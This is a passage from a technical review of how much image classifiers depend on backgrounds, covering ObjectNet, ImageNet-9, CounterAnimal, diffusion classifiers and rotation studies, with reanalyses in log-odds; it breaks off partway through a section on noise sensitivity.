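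With a strong adjustment, the generator may stop drawing the intended object. Researchers commonly remove such pictures by using CLIP to score how well each one matches the class name. On pictures that people had labelled, this caught 90% of the bad ones but also discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of those good pictures were hard for classifiers, so the measured loss of accuracy was too small. Dünkel and colleagues combined four measures of similarity from CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. Their filter caught 88% of the bad pictures and discarded only 12% of the good ones. ImageNet-D has the opposite bias because it keeps only pictures that classifiers got wrong, which exaggerates the loss of accuracy.

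### Sorting real photographs

Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, sorted existing photographs without using a generator. They took Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have listed the objects present, and grouped the photographs of each class by what else they contain, such as cats with sinks or cats with fences. This produced 12,868 overlapping sets across 410 classes. They used the overlap to compute a distance between any two settings, with sets that share more photographs counting as closer.

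In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 400 photographs and tested them on 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. The training cats were always on sofas or beds, and the researchers changed only the setting of the training dogs. When that setting was the one most similar to shelves, ordinary training gave 84.4% accuracy. With less and less similar settings, accuracy fell to 60.5%, 35.7% and 24.0%. Guessing would have scored 50%. The last network misclassified most of the dogs as cats, probably because it had learned to associate indoor furniture with cats.

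These photographs have no editing artifacts, but dogs near shelves may differ from other dogs in breed, pose or size. A tag also shows only that a shelf is somewhere in the picture. More importantly, the experiment tests networks trained on a deliberately skewed set of photographs. It shows that a network can come to rely on the setting, but not how much ready-made ImageNet classifiers do, so it has no comparable ImageNet-9 result. *$A^2$* (2026) similarly uses MetaShift, training on eight kinds of animal in some settings and testing in others. CounterAnimal, a later set that sorts animal photographs into common and uncommon backgrounds, is used to test ready-made models.

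### Classifiers made from image generators

A diffusion model can also do the classifying. Researchers add noise to a photograph and ask the model to predict that noise once for each candidate label, with the label as the prompt. The answer is the label c that gives the smallest average value of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that they added, z_t is the noisy image (in the compressed form the model works with), t is the noise level and ε_θ is the model's prediction. If the model predicts the noise better when told "dog" than when told "boat", the answer is "dog".

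In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (July 2026), Fathi, Ayar and colleagues tested how much diffusion classifiers depend on the background. They compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a version of CLIP with the same text component. The images came from ImageNet-B, which shows each object on its original background and on four altered ones. A generator repainted two of the altered backgrounds, one from the object's class name and the other from a caption written by the captioning model BLIP. The other two have a colour or texture that conflicts with the object. Fathi and colleagues added a version with no background and tested 20 classes, with 525 images in each condition.

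| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Repainted from class name | 96.95% | 99.62% |
| Repainted from caption | 84.95% | 94.48% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |
| None | 81.30% | 97.14% |

Both models do better than on the originals when the generator repaints the background from the class name. The generator probably painted settings typical of each class. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting because of this risk.

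Fathi and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier relies far more on the background than OpenCLIP does. They describe its losses on conflicting colours and textures as 15 to 19 points, against about two for OpenCLIP, but OpenCLIP's losses in their own figures are 5.5 and 7.4 points. The remaining difference also depends on the scale. The two models are about equally sensitive in log-odds, where the diffusion classifier loses 1.17 on colour and 1.40 on texture, and OpenCLIP loses 1.23 and 1.46. The diffusion classifier loses more points mainly because it starts from a lower accuracy.

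The images without a background give stronger evidence. The diffusion classifier loses 10.1 points on them and OpenCLIP loses 0.4. In log-odds, the losses are 0.90 and 0.15. OpenCLIP's log-odds are imprecise because it got only 13 of the 525 originals wrong, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the gap. The diffusion classifier apparently needs some background, though the blank surroundings may also hurt a model that learned to reconstruct whole pictures.

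Fathi and colleagues trace the problem to the scoring rule, which adds up the error over the whole image. Suppose a dog fills 20% of a picture and the sea fills the rest. The label "dog" gives an average error of 0.90 on the dog's area and 0.95 on the sea, while "boat" gives 1.00 and 0.90. The totals are

dog: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.94
boat: 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.92

The answer is "boat", although the lead of "dog" over "boat" on the animal is larger than the lead of "boat" over "dog" on the sea. The figures are invented. OpenCLIP does not use this rule, because it compares a summary of the whole image with a summary of each label.

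As evidence, Fathi and colleagues report that the background has more error than the object at every noise level. The object's error is 40% to 50% of the background's on ordinary backgrounds, and 25% to 35% on conflicting colours and textures. But a large background error affects the answer only if it differs between labels, since an error common to all of them cancels out, and the ratio does not measure that difference. A more direct test would be to score only the object's pixels and see whether accuracy recovers.

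A separate experiment gives the explanation some support. In pictures of several objects, the diffusion classifier had to reject a caption that named one object wrongly. Its accuracy was 95.3% when the wrongly named object was the largest and 58.5% when it was a smaller one. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 99.7% to 76.8%. Large areas seem to affect the diffusion classifier's answer more, and in most photographs of a small object the largest area is the background.

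## ObjectNet's photographs of objects against random backgrounds

MetaShift sorts photographs that people had already taken, so a dog appears beside a shelf only if somebody photographed one there. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues instead picked a room at random for each photograph and paid somebody to take an object there and photograph it. These pictures have no pasted edges, and the room doesn't depend on where people usually keep the object.

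### How the workers took the photographs

The photographers were 5,982 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They used their own phones and their own belongings. Software drew three settings for every photograph:

| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Background | Kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom |
| Camera viewpoint | From the top, at 45 degrees or from the side |
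| Rotation of the object | 50 orientations spread evenly over a sphere |

These settings make 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations. An average class has about 160 photographs, so it covers at most about a quarter of the combinations.

Each worker saw ten object names and either chose one they owned or asked for ten more. The software offered rarer objects more often to keep the classes similar in size. Barbu and colleagues described each object in one to four words, without a picture, to avoid steering workers towards typical examples. Only forks and spoons came with rough sketches. The phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as "front" and "top" for a chair, and an animation turned the box to the required pose. In the assigned room, the worker held or propped up the object to match the box, which also appeared over the camera's view. Workers came within about 20 degrees of the requested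 rotation.

To choose the classes, Barbu and colleagues listed 420 household objects. They dropped 55 that were hard to move, unsafe, confusing, private or alive, and another 52 that were too rare. That left 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet.

Workers confirmed that each picture showed the right object and was not too blurry. The researchers then had people check all 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000, as many as ImageNet has test images. About 23% of the photographs showed a screen instead of a real object. Another 20% came from places where many workers seemed to be working together, which would have repeated the same backgrounds. About 10% had the wrong room, a face or private information. The checkers rejected a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, because a stricter check might have left only pictures that people find easy.

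ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to adjust any model. Every image has a red border one pixel wide, which lets people recognise the image if they find it in a training set. Testers must remove the border before testing.

ObjectNet's photographs are all taken indoors, in random rooms, and show objects that a person can pick up or move. The dataset has no animals, which make up seven of ImageNet-9's nine classes, so the two tests measure reliance on the background for almost entirely different objects.

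### A drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, each among the best of its time: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). They used only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's photographs of those classes. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 60% to 80% on plungers, safety pins and drills, and under 5% on French presses, pitchers and plates.

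People did far better, with seven annotators reaching about 95% when asked which objects were present in a scene. Borji points out that this is a different task from naming one isolated object, and that some photographs are very hard for people too. He thought a tennis racket and a shovel were almost unrecognisable, and he found a few pictures with the wrong label.

The drop alone doesn't measure background reliance, because the rotations, viewpoints, objects, cameras and lighting changed along with the backgrounds. The BG-Gap avoids this problem by using the same cut-out objects in both its image sets, but ObjectNet has no such matched images, since each worker photographed whatever objects they had available.

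Classifiers lose accuracy on new photographs even when nobody randomises anything. ImageNetV2 is a second test set whose makers closely followed ImageNet's original procedure. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, a follow-up to his first analysis, Borji (2021) reports that the best networks scored about 11 points lower on it. If using new photographs lowers accuracy on ObjectNet by a similar amount, that would account for about a quarter of the drop on ObjectNet.

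Barbu and colleagues argue that the three controls, not other peculiarities of the photographs, make ObjectNet difficult. To support this, they made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its images. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per class, to 45% with 16 and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average.

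The slow improvement suggests that unfamiliar cameras and slightly different labels don't fully explain the loss, since a new last layer could learn to adjust for them. Still, accuracy recovered by 21 points, about half of the original loss. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the different controls. A network whose earlier layers respond poorly to upside-down chairs would improve just as slowly as one that relies on dining-room backgrounds to recognize chairs.

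### The breakdown by room, rotation and viewpoint

Each photograph is labeled with its background, rotation and viewpoint, so Barbu and colleagues could compare ResNet-152's accuracy across these settings. For each class, they ranked the settings from best to worst, then averaged the ranked results over the classes. The gap between the best and worst settings was 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They conclude that these three factors explain much of the lost accuracy, and that keeping only the better settings mostly restores ImageNet accuracy.

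The 15-point gap between the best and worst rooms overstates the background's share of the drop, because overall accuracy is an average over all four rooms, including the good ones. If the four accuracies are evenly spaced, the average is 7.5 points below the best room, and random rooms would account for 7.5 points of the 40-to-45-point drop.

Even that may be too much, because ranking the rooms separately for each class produces a gap by chance. Suppose the room makes no difference, and ResNet-152 has a 29% chance of being right on every photograph. A class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. The standard deviation of an accuracy measured on 41 photographs is

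√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) = 7.1 points

On average, the best of four such accuracies is 2.06 standard deviations, or 14.6 points, above the worst. Some classes are much easier than others, which lowers the expected gap to perhaps 12 or 13 points. Chance could therefore produce most of the 15-point background effect that Barbu and colleagues report. This assumes that they ranked the rooms and measured the gap on the same photographs, as their description suggests.

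For viewpoint, with three settings and about 55 photographs in each, the same calculation gives a chance gap of 9 or 10 points, so more of the reported 15-point gap is probably real. For rotation, the calculation requires knowing how Barbu and colleagues grouped the 50 orientations. Each class has only about three photographs per orientation, so ranking all 50 would produce a gap far larger than 20 points by chance.

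A researcher could avoid the problem by ranking the rooms on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half. If the room made no difference, the gap would then average zero.

The breakdown by room can also understate the effect of the background. ImageNet's benches are typically park benches, so a kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom are all odd places for one. If a network loses accuracy on benches in every room, comparing the rooms will not reveal that loss. The four labels also describe the pixels poorly, because Barbu and colleagues did not tell workers where in the room to put the object or how cluttered the surroundings should be. One photograph labelled "kitchen" might show a crowded counter, and another a bare wall that looks much like one in a bedroom.

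### What rotation costs by itself

Researchers have used 3D models of objects to test the effect of rotation, because they can turn a model to any angle while keeping everything else the same. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) rendered 17 objects, including a jeep, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, and turned each one about one axis at a time in steps of two degrees. They placed each object against two photographs that suited it, such as a road for a truck, and against a plain grey background. They kept only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised at least 90% of the time when upright, so that failures in other poses would come mainly from the pose.

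Across 38 networks, accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower on the rotated objects than on nearly upright ones. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for an EfficientNet trained on about 300 million images, and the largest was 45.5. Networks did worst when the object was rotated by 90 degrees.

Two thirds of those images had a photographic background, so the 29.5 points may include an effect of the scenery. In Abbas and Deny's tests with only grey backgrounds, turning the object about all three axes lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than turning it about one. Turning it about all three and also making it smaller lowered accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 points from the usual poses. Even without scenery, these losses ranged from well below to far above the 40 to 45 points lost on ObjectNet.

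*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used images of 51 objects from ImageNet's classes with no background. Viewers chose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%. Five leading image networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones.

That fall of 32.5 points is probably larger than random rotation would cause. Ollikka and colleagues had chosen 45 of the 96 rotated images because another network, an EfficientNet, got them wrong. The five networks scored 54.2% on those images and 80.0% on the rest. The EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, so a fairer mixture would be

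0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% = 76.3%

which is about 23 points below the upright score. This is still a heavy loss on a question with only two possible answers.

People with unlimited time got 98.9% of the rotated objects right. When each image appeared for only 40 milliseconds, followed by a screen of visual noise, they got 69.8% right, about the same as the networks. Some models that take both images and text did much better than the networks. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, scored 97.7% and GPT-4o scored 84.8%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%.

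Neither study shows exactly how much rotation lowers accuracy on ObjectNet. Both used objects with a clear upright pose, and Ollikka and colleagues left out objects like pens, which people photograph at any angle. ObjectNet has many such objects, including pens and batteries, and rotating them should matter less. The actual rotations in its photographs are also less evenly spread than the requested ones, because some poses are hard to hold. But the two studies make it plausible that rotation explains a large part of the drop.

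Viewpoint alone may lower accuracy less in ordinary photographs. Abbas and Deny also took about 10,000 images from videos filmed by people walking around a real object, such as a toaster or a bicycle. The networks averaged 5.2 points lower on these images than on ImageNetV2. Walking around an object shows it from all sides but never upside down, and probably gives fewer views from directly above than ObjectNet has.

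The effects of rotation and background can also interact. For most of the 38 networks, replacing a suitable background photograph with plain grey lowered accuracy on rotated objects. A road apparently still helped them recognise a tipped-over jeep, just as a blurred street helps people recognise a blob as a car. The best networks were more accurate on grey, perhaps because an upright road conflicts with a tipped-over jeep. A random room could therefore affect a weak network more when the object is also in a strange pose, as it usually is in ObjectNet.

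So the background has no fixed share of the drop. Abbas and Deny found that a simple rule predicted most networks' accuracy on objects that were both rotated and made smaller:

P(correct with both) = P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when smaller)

Suppose the same rule held for ObjectNet's controls, and that a network would get 85% right with only the room randomised, 70% with only the rotation and 85% with only the viewpoint. (These figures are invented.) With all three randomised, it would get 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 51%. Randomising only the room lowers accuracy by 15 points, from 100% to 85%. Putting the object back in its usual room while the other two stay random raises it by only about 9 points, from 51% to 60%. Either figure is a reasonable measure of the background's effect.

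### Cropping the photographs to the object

Borji attributes much of the drop to ObjectNet's photographs showing several objects, while the networks learned from ImageNet pictures that often show one. In his 2020 reanalysis, he drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 shared classes. He then gave six networks only the part of each photograph inside the box.

In Borji's own code, cropping the photographs raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Compared with the published results, cropping recovered only about 10 to 15 points of the loss. The figures differ because Borji's networks did worse on whole photographs than those of Barbu and colleagues, whose code he could not get. He suspects that they averaged predictions over several altered copies of each image, which he did not do. Both figures are rough, but Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would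 remain even if cropping added 30 points to the published accuracies.

The effect is clearest for bananas, which the networks recognised 26.88% of the time in whole photographs and 70.3% of the time in crops. Nearly all the networks recognised safety pins easily with or without cropping, and Borji noticed that the safety pin photographs usually show a single pin in somebody's hand, at about the same distance from the camera.

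Cropping also enlarges the object, because the crop is stretched to fill the network's fixed input size, which was 224 by 224 pixels in Borji's later experiments. If a banana's box takes up a third of the photograph's width and a third of its height, the network receives it at about 75 by 75 pixels before cropping and 224 by 224 after, nine times the area. Most networks lost a great deal of accuracy when Abbas and Deny shrank upright objects on a plain grey background, so enlarging the banana could improve the score even if there were no scenery to remove.

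The crop also removes other objects that the network could correctly name. If a mug stands next to the banana, "coffee mug" is a correct label for something in the photograph but counts as an error. This is background reliance in the strict sense, because pixels outside the banana affect the answer. But the network has named a different object rather than mistaking the banana for something else because of its surroundings. Top-5 accuracy counts some of these cases as correct, but not when several other objects are in view.

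Barbu and colleagues, by contrast, say that the objects in their photographs are mostly in the centre and seldom hidden, and that many backgrounds are not very cluttered. Borji gives no count of the objects per photograph, and he concedes in his 2020 paper that he had not measured the clutter. The large gain from cropping favours his view, but cropping could also help by enlarging objects that stand alone in a big room.

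The crop doesn't remove all of the background either. In his 2021 follow-up, Borji found that the object filled only about 58% of its box in a sample of 1,000 COCO photographs from ten classes, such as chair, book and sheep. He used this sample for a cleaner comparison of three versions of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, one fine-tuned on whole images, one on boxes, and one on the object alone against a dark background.

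| Version trained and tested on | Accuracy on 300 test images |
|---|---|
| Whole images | 66.9% |
| Boxes | 78.0% |
| The object alone | 80.3% |

Going from whole images to boxes gains 11.1 points, but it enlarges the object as well as removing most of the background. Going from boxes to the object alone removes the rest of the background, presumably without changing the object's size. It gains 2.3 points, or seven images out of 300, which is well within sampling error. Either the remaining background matters little or the test is too small to detect its effect. Each version was also trained and tested on the same kind of image, so the table measures how useful each kind of image is for learning, not how much an ordinary classifier relies on the background.

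If clutter were the main problem, object detectors, which are built for cluttered scenes, should do better. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) tested two detectors trained on COCO. Their average precision, which measures how well they find and name objects, was 51.2 and 49.1 on COCO but only 23.9 and 20.3 on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 shared classes. These low scores are weaker evidence against the clutter explanation than they seem, because Borji marked only one object in each photograph. A detector that also correctly found the chairs around a table with a banana on it would probably have lost points for them, so the figures exaggerate how badly the detectors did.

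### What a current ObjectNet score can tell

The six networks from 2019 are long out of date, but researchers still use ObjectNet's photographs. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) studies how to protect models that match images to text against tiny adversarial changes to pixels. Its tests include ObjectNet, sketches, artistic renderings, and photographs chosen because standard models fail on them. *DINOv3* (2025) describes the successor to DINOv2 and uses ObjectNet to test how well a classifier built on the model handles photographs unlike its training images.

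Used that way, ObjectNet gives a single accuracy score, which combines the effect of the room with every other source of error. A network that gets 80% of the photographs right can have failed on at most 20% of them because of the room, while one that gets 29% right may have lost anywhere from 0 to 71 points to it. A high score is therefore good evidence that random household rooms do little harm, but a low score is no evidence that the network relies on backgrounds. Even a high score covers only movable objects indoors, so it would not show whether the same network can recognise an airplane in front of a building, where most of Karl Li's classifiers did badly.

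Comparing two models' scores is harder. *DINOv3* reports that an extra round of training with larger images slightly lowered its model's ObjectNet accuracy at low resolutions and raised it at higher ones. On ImageNet, resolution made little difference. The ObjectNet backgrounds were the same throughout, so the gain came from seeing the photographs in more detail. This would be expected if many ObjectNet objects are small in the frame, as Borji's crops also suggest.

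A test is also easier when the model has fewer possible answers. An ordinary ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, while a model such as CLIP chooses among whatever names the tester supplies, which could be the 113 ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet or all 313. The wording around the names also affects accuracy. Abbas and Deny raised CLIP's accuracy on rotated objects slightly by adding words such as "upside-down" to the text.

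Most importantly, newer models may have become better at recognising rotated objects. Ollikka and colleagues tested models that take images and text on rotated objects with no background, and found a 35-point difference between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So two models could differ by as much on ObjectNet even if they relied equally on the background.

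## Whether more accurate models depend on the background less

A classifier can improve on ImageNet by recognising objects better, by learning more from their surroundings, or both. In 2020 Xiao and colleagues looked for signs of each by running ImageNet-trained networks of different strengths on the versions of ImageNet-9. The weakest was MobileNet-v3s, with 67.9% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, and the strongest scored 80.0%. Their accuracies on four of the versions were:

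| Version | MobileNet-v3s | Strongest network | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0% | 96.8% | 5.8 |
| Only-BG-T (no object) | 15.7% | 20.6% | 4.9 |
| Mixed-Same | 69.7% | 85.4% | 15.7 |
| Mixed-Rand | 56.1% | 77.6% | 21.5 |

Accuracy rose even on images without the object, but it rose most on Mixed-Rand, so the BG-Gap shrank from 13.6 to 7.8 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less".

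Accuracy on Only-BG-T, which removes the object from each image, generally rises with ImageNet accuracy, but irregularly. EfficientNet-b0 is 9.3 points more accurate on ImageNet than MobileNet-v3s, yet it scored only 11.9% on Only-BG-T. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks may be unable to reach their reported accuracies without the background, or that their design or training may make them favor it. A simpler possibility is that a stronger network extracts more information from any part of a photograph. Under Torralba and Sinha's formula, even an ideal classifier would learn how backgrounds relate to labels, but would need that knowledge only when the object is unclear.

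### Thirty-two networks with the object whited out

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same two trends at about the same time. They tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet test photographs, first with a white patch over the object and then with the object on a plain white or textured background. They left out photographs in which the object filled less than 5% of the frame, because most networks still gave the right answer when an object as small as a ping-pong ball was covered.

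These are their results for seven of the networks with the object covered:

| Network | Whole photographs | Object covered in white |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 76.5% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 81.7% | 2.28% |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 84.6% | 3.75% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 87.4% | 5.88% |

The last network scores 5.0 points higher than ResNet-18 on backgrounds and 13.1 points higher on whole photographs. But its odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) are seven times ResNet-18's on backgrounds and 2.4 times on whole photographs. So networks improve faster at classifying the whole image if one measures improvement in points, and faster at using the background if one measures it in odds.

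Some of the background gain may come from objects that the patches missed. Sehwag and colleagues cite a photograph in which annotators marked only some of the ants. To account for such errors, they compare each network with ResNet-18, assuming that the errors affect every network. But a stronger network is presumably better at spotting the unmarked ants, so the comparison doesn't remove the problem.

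Sehwag and colleagues found that networks with higher ordinary accuracy lost less accuracy on plain and textured backgrounds. On VOC12 photographs, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white backgrounds and to 46% on textured ones. The study had no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so these figures include any loss caused by cutting out the objects.

### The same gaps in log-odds

In the toy model of pasting, weak evidence about the object can widen the BG-Gap even when the background counts just as much. A network like MobileNet-v3s may have a wider gap for the same reason, if it is simply worse at recognising objects.

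Log-odds remove this effect if the toy model holds. For MobileNet-v3s, the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand is

ln(0.697 / 0.303) − ln(0.561 / 0.439) = 0.833 − 0.245 = 0.59

and for the strongest ImageNet-trained network it is

ln(0.854 / 0.146) − ln(0.776 / 0.224) = 1.766 − 1.242 = 0.52

The same calculation for all ten networks in Xiao and colleagues' comparison gives:

| Training set and accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
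|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 67.9% on ImageNet (MobileNet-v3s) | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, 77.2% (EfficientNet-b0) | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet, 77.6% (ResNet-50) | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet, 78.5% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, 80.0% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 0.52 |
| IN-9L, 86.7% on Original | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| IN-9L, 95.7% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 | 1.06 |
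| IN-9L, 96.3% (ResNet-50) | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 1.06 |
| IN-9L, 97.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 | 1.00 |
| IN-9L, 97.6% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 | 1.05 |

Among the networks trained on IN-9L, the gap is nine points smaller for the strongest network than for the weakest, but in log-odds it stays between 1.00 and 1.06. On this scale, the better networks are better at recognising objects but use the background about as much as the weaker ones.

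The ImageNet-trained networks show a less consistent pattern. Each log-odds gap has a sampling error of roughly 0.1 either way, so gaps of 0.59 and 0.52 are indistinguishable. The gaps of the middle networks also don't follow the order of their accuracy on either scale. ResNet-50 has the smallest gap, although two of the others are more accurate. Five networks with this much scatter can't establish a trend.

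Log-odds can mislead in the other direction when some photographs are harder than others. Suppose half the photographs in a test set are easy, with the object supplying evidence F = 4, and half are hard, with F = 0. The background adds or subtracts 0.5, so the total evidence for each photograph differs by 1.0 between the matching and mismatched versions. A better network has F two units higher on every photograph and uses the background in the same way.

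| Network | Matching background | Mismatched background | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (F = 4 or 0) | 80.6% | 67.4% | 13.2 | 0.70 |
| Better (F = 6 or 2) | 96.1% | 90.7% | 5.5 | 0.94 |

The gap in percentage points falls by more than half and the gap in log-odds rises by a third, even though the use of the background has not changed. A constant gap in log-odds might therefore hide a real decline in background reliance. Percentage points are still the right measure of how many extra mistakes an unusual setting will cause, and for that purpose the 2020 claim holds, apart from the irregularities above. These figures do not establish the stronger claim that better networks give the background less weight.

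### Stronger classifiers on the hardest pairing

The most accurate network that Xiao and colleagues tested scored 80.0% on ImageNet, while the most accurate in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* scored 88.9%. Classifiers that were less accurate on ImageNet tended to lose more accuracy when Karl Li's hardest pairing replaced random pairings. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and this loss was −0.91 on the first set of photographs and −0.80 on the second, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exact opposites. On the second set, MobileNetV3-Small lost 8.5 points and EVA Giant, the most accurate classifier in the half used for testing, lost 4.6.

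The logistic curve explains less of this trend than of the one on ImageNet-9, because Li's composites are much harder. On the first set, MobileNetV3-Small fell from 33.1% to 23.2%, a drop of 0.49 in log-odds. The same drop in log-odds would lower a classifier's accuracy by about 12 points from 50%, 9 from 80% and 5 from 90%. The curve alone would halve the loss in points only for classifiers scoring around 90% on the random pairings, and the 18 classifiers in that comparison averaged 49.8%. So the stronger classifiers probably rely less on these backgrounds, or at least handle the pasting better.

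The stronger classifiers had often seen more data. Li sorted the 20 by the training data that their developers reported, and measured their losses against the average over all 64 combinations of object and background:

| Training data | Classifiers | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000-class ImageNet set alone | 15 | 8.0 points | 7.2 points | 7.7 points |
| Further data | 5 | 3.3 points | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |

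The difference between the groups is reliably above zero on all three sets, but four of the five classifiers with further data are also the four most accurate of the 20. Li's individual results can roughly separate the effects of accuracy and extra data. Among the 15 trained on ImageNet alone, the rank correlation between accuracy and loss on the second set works out at −0.85, so extra data cannot be the whole explanation. FocalNet-B, one of the 15, had the smallest loss of the half, 1.8 points. ReXNet-R, which had further data, lost 7.7 points, while XCiT-S24, with the same ImageNet accuracy and no further data, lost 3.2. Individual losses are uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, so the correlation is stronger evidence than any one pair.

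Harder backgrounds had little effect on which classifiers were more accurate. On the second set, Li found 79 pairs of classifiers in which one was reliably more accurate than the other over all the combinations. On the hardest background pairing, the leader fell reliably behind in only one of those 79 pairs, and its deficit was not reliably larger than the two points Li required to count a reversal.

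### Animals in common and uncommon settings

Unedited photographs give a less simple answer. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called CounterAnimal from iNaturalist, a wildlife photo-sharing site. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal on a list drawn from ImageNet's classes, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a single CLIP model, ViT-B/32 trained on the LAION-400M collection of captioned web images, and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. CounterAnimal contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. The CLIP model recognised 97.62%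 of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass.

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for some of the models they tested, with the losses also converted to log-odds. The name after each CLIP model is its training dataset. The makers of DFN-5B filtered it strictly for quality.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 59.56% | 39.24% | 20.3 | 0.82 |
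| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.4 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 84.97% | 74.98% | 10.0 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-L (ImageNet) | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.7 | 0.62 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.5 | 0.73 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.1 | 0.90 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (LAION-2B) | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.0 | 0.88 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (LAION-2B) | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.6 | 0.75 |
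| CLIP ViT-H/14 (DFN-5B) | 88.55% | 79.13% | 9.4 | 0.71 |

Among models trained the same way, those with higher accuracy on the easy photographs generally lose fewer percentage points of accuracy on the hard ones, as in 2020. The improvement is smaller and less consistent when the loss is measured in log-odds. By that measure, AlexNet and ResNet-50 lose about the same amount, and OpenAI's larger CLIP model loses more than its smaller one.

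Comparing models trained in different ways gives evidence against a simple link between accuracy and dependence on the background. CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 score within half a point of each other on the easy photographs, but on the hard ones CLIP's accuracy drops by 15.1 points and ViT-B/16's by 10.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that these backgrounds affect ImageNet models less than CLIP.

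CLIP was at a disadvantage in this comparison because photographs were classed as hard based on the failures of a CLIP model, with no input from the ImageNet models. That CLIP model loses 30.2 points, while another of the same design, trained by OpenAI, loses 23.5. Wang and colleagues exclude the model's design and training data when they compare CLIP models of different sizes, but they cannot remove the bias from the comparison with ImageNet models. A set built from the failures of an ImageNet network might have favoured CLIP.

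The hard photographs may also show less of the animal. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) notes that animals in the uncommon settings are often so well camouflaged that people struggle to find them, while many in the common settings appear against a white background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on the background cannot explain all of the losses. The ImageNet results fit this objection, since ImageNet models lose 8 to 20 points on photographs selected using a different model.

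*From What to How* (2025) suggests the opposite about CLIP. It measured how often models score a true member of a class above a distractor, such as an image that only shares a misleading feature with the class. CLIP resisted such features better than linear classifiers did, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. The distractors are not background swaps, but the result weakens the case that CounterAnimal's ranking holds for CLIP in general.

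### Noise on the object and noise around it

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to either the object or the background in about 26,000 ImageNet images from ten classes, using object outlines drawn by people. If accuracy falls more when the noise covers the object, the model relies more on the object than on the background.

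To compare models that tolerate noise differently, they defined relative foreground sensitivity:

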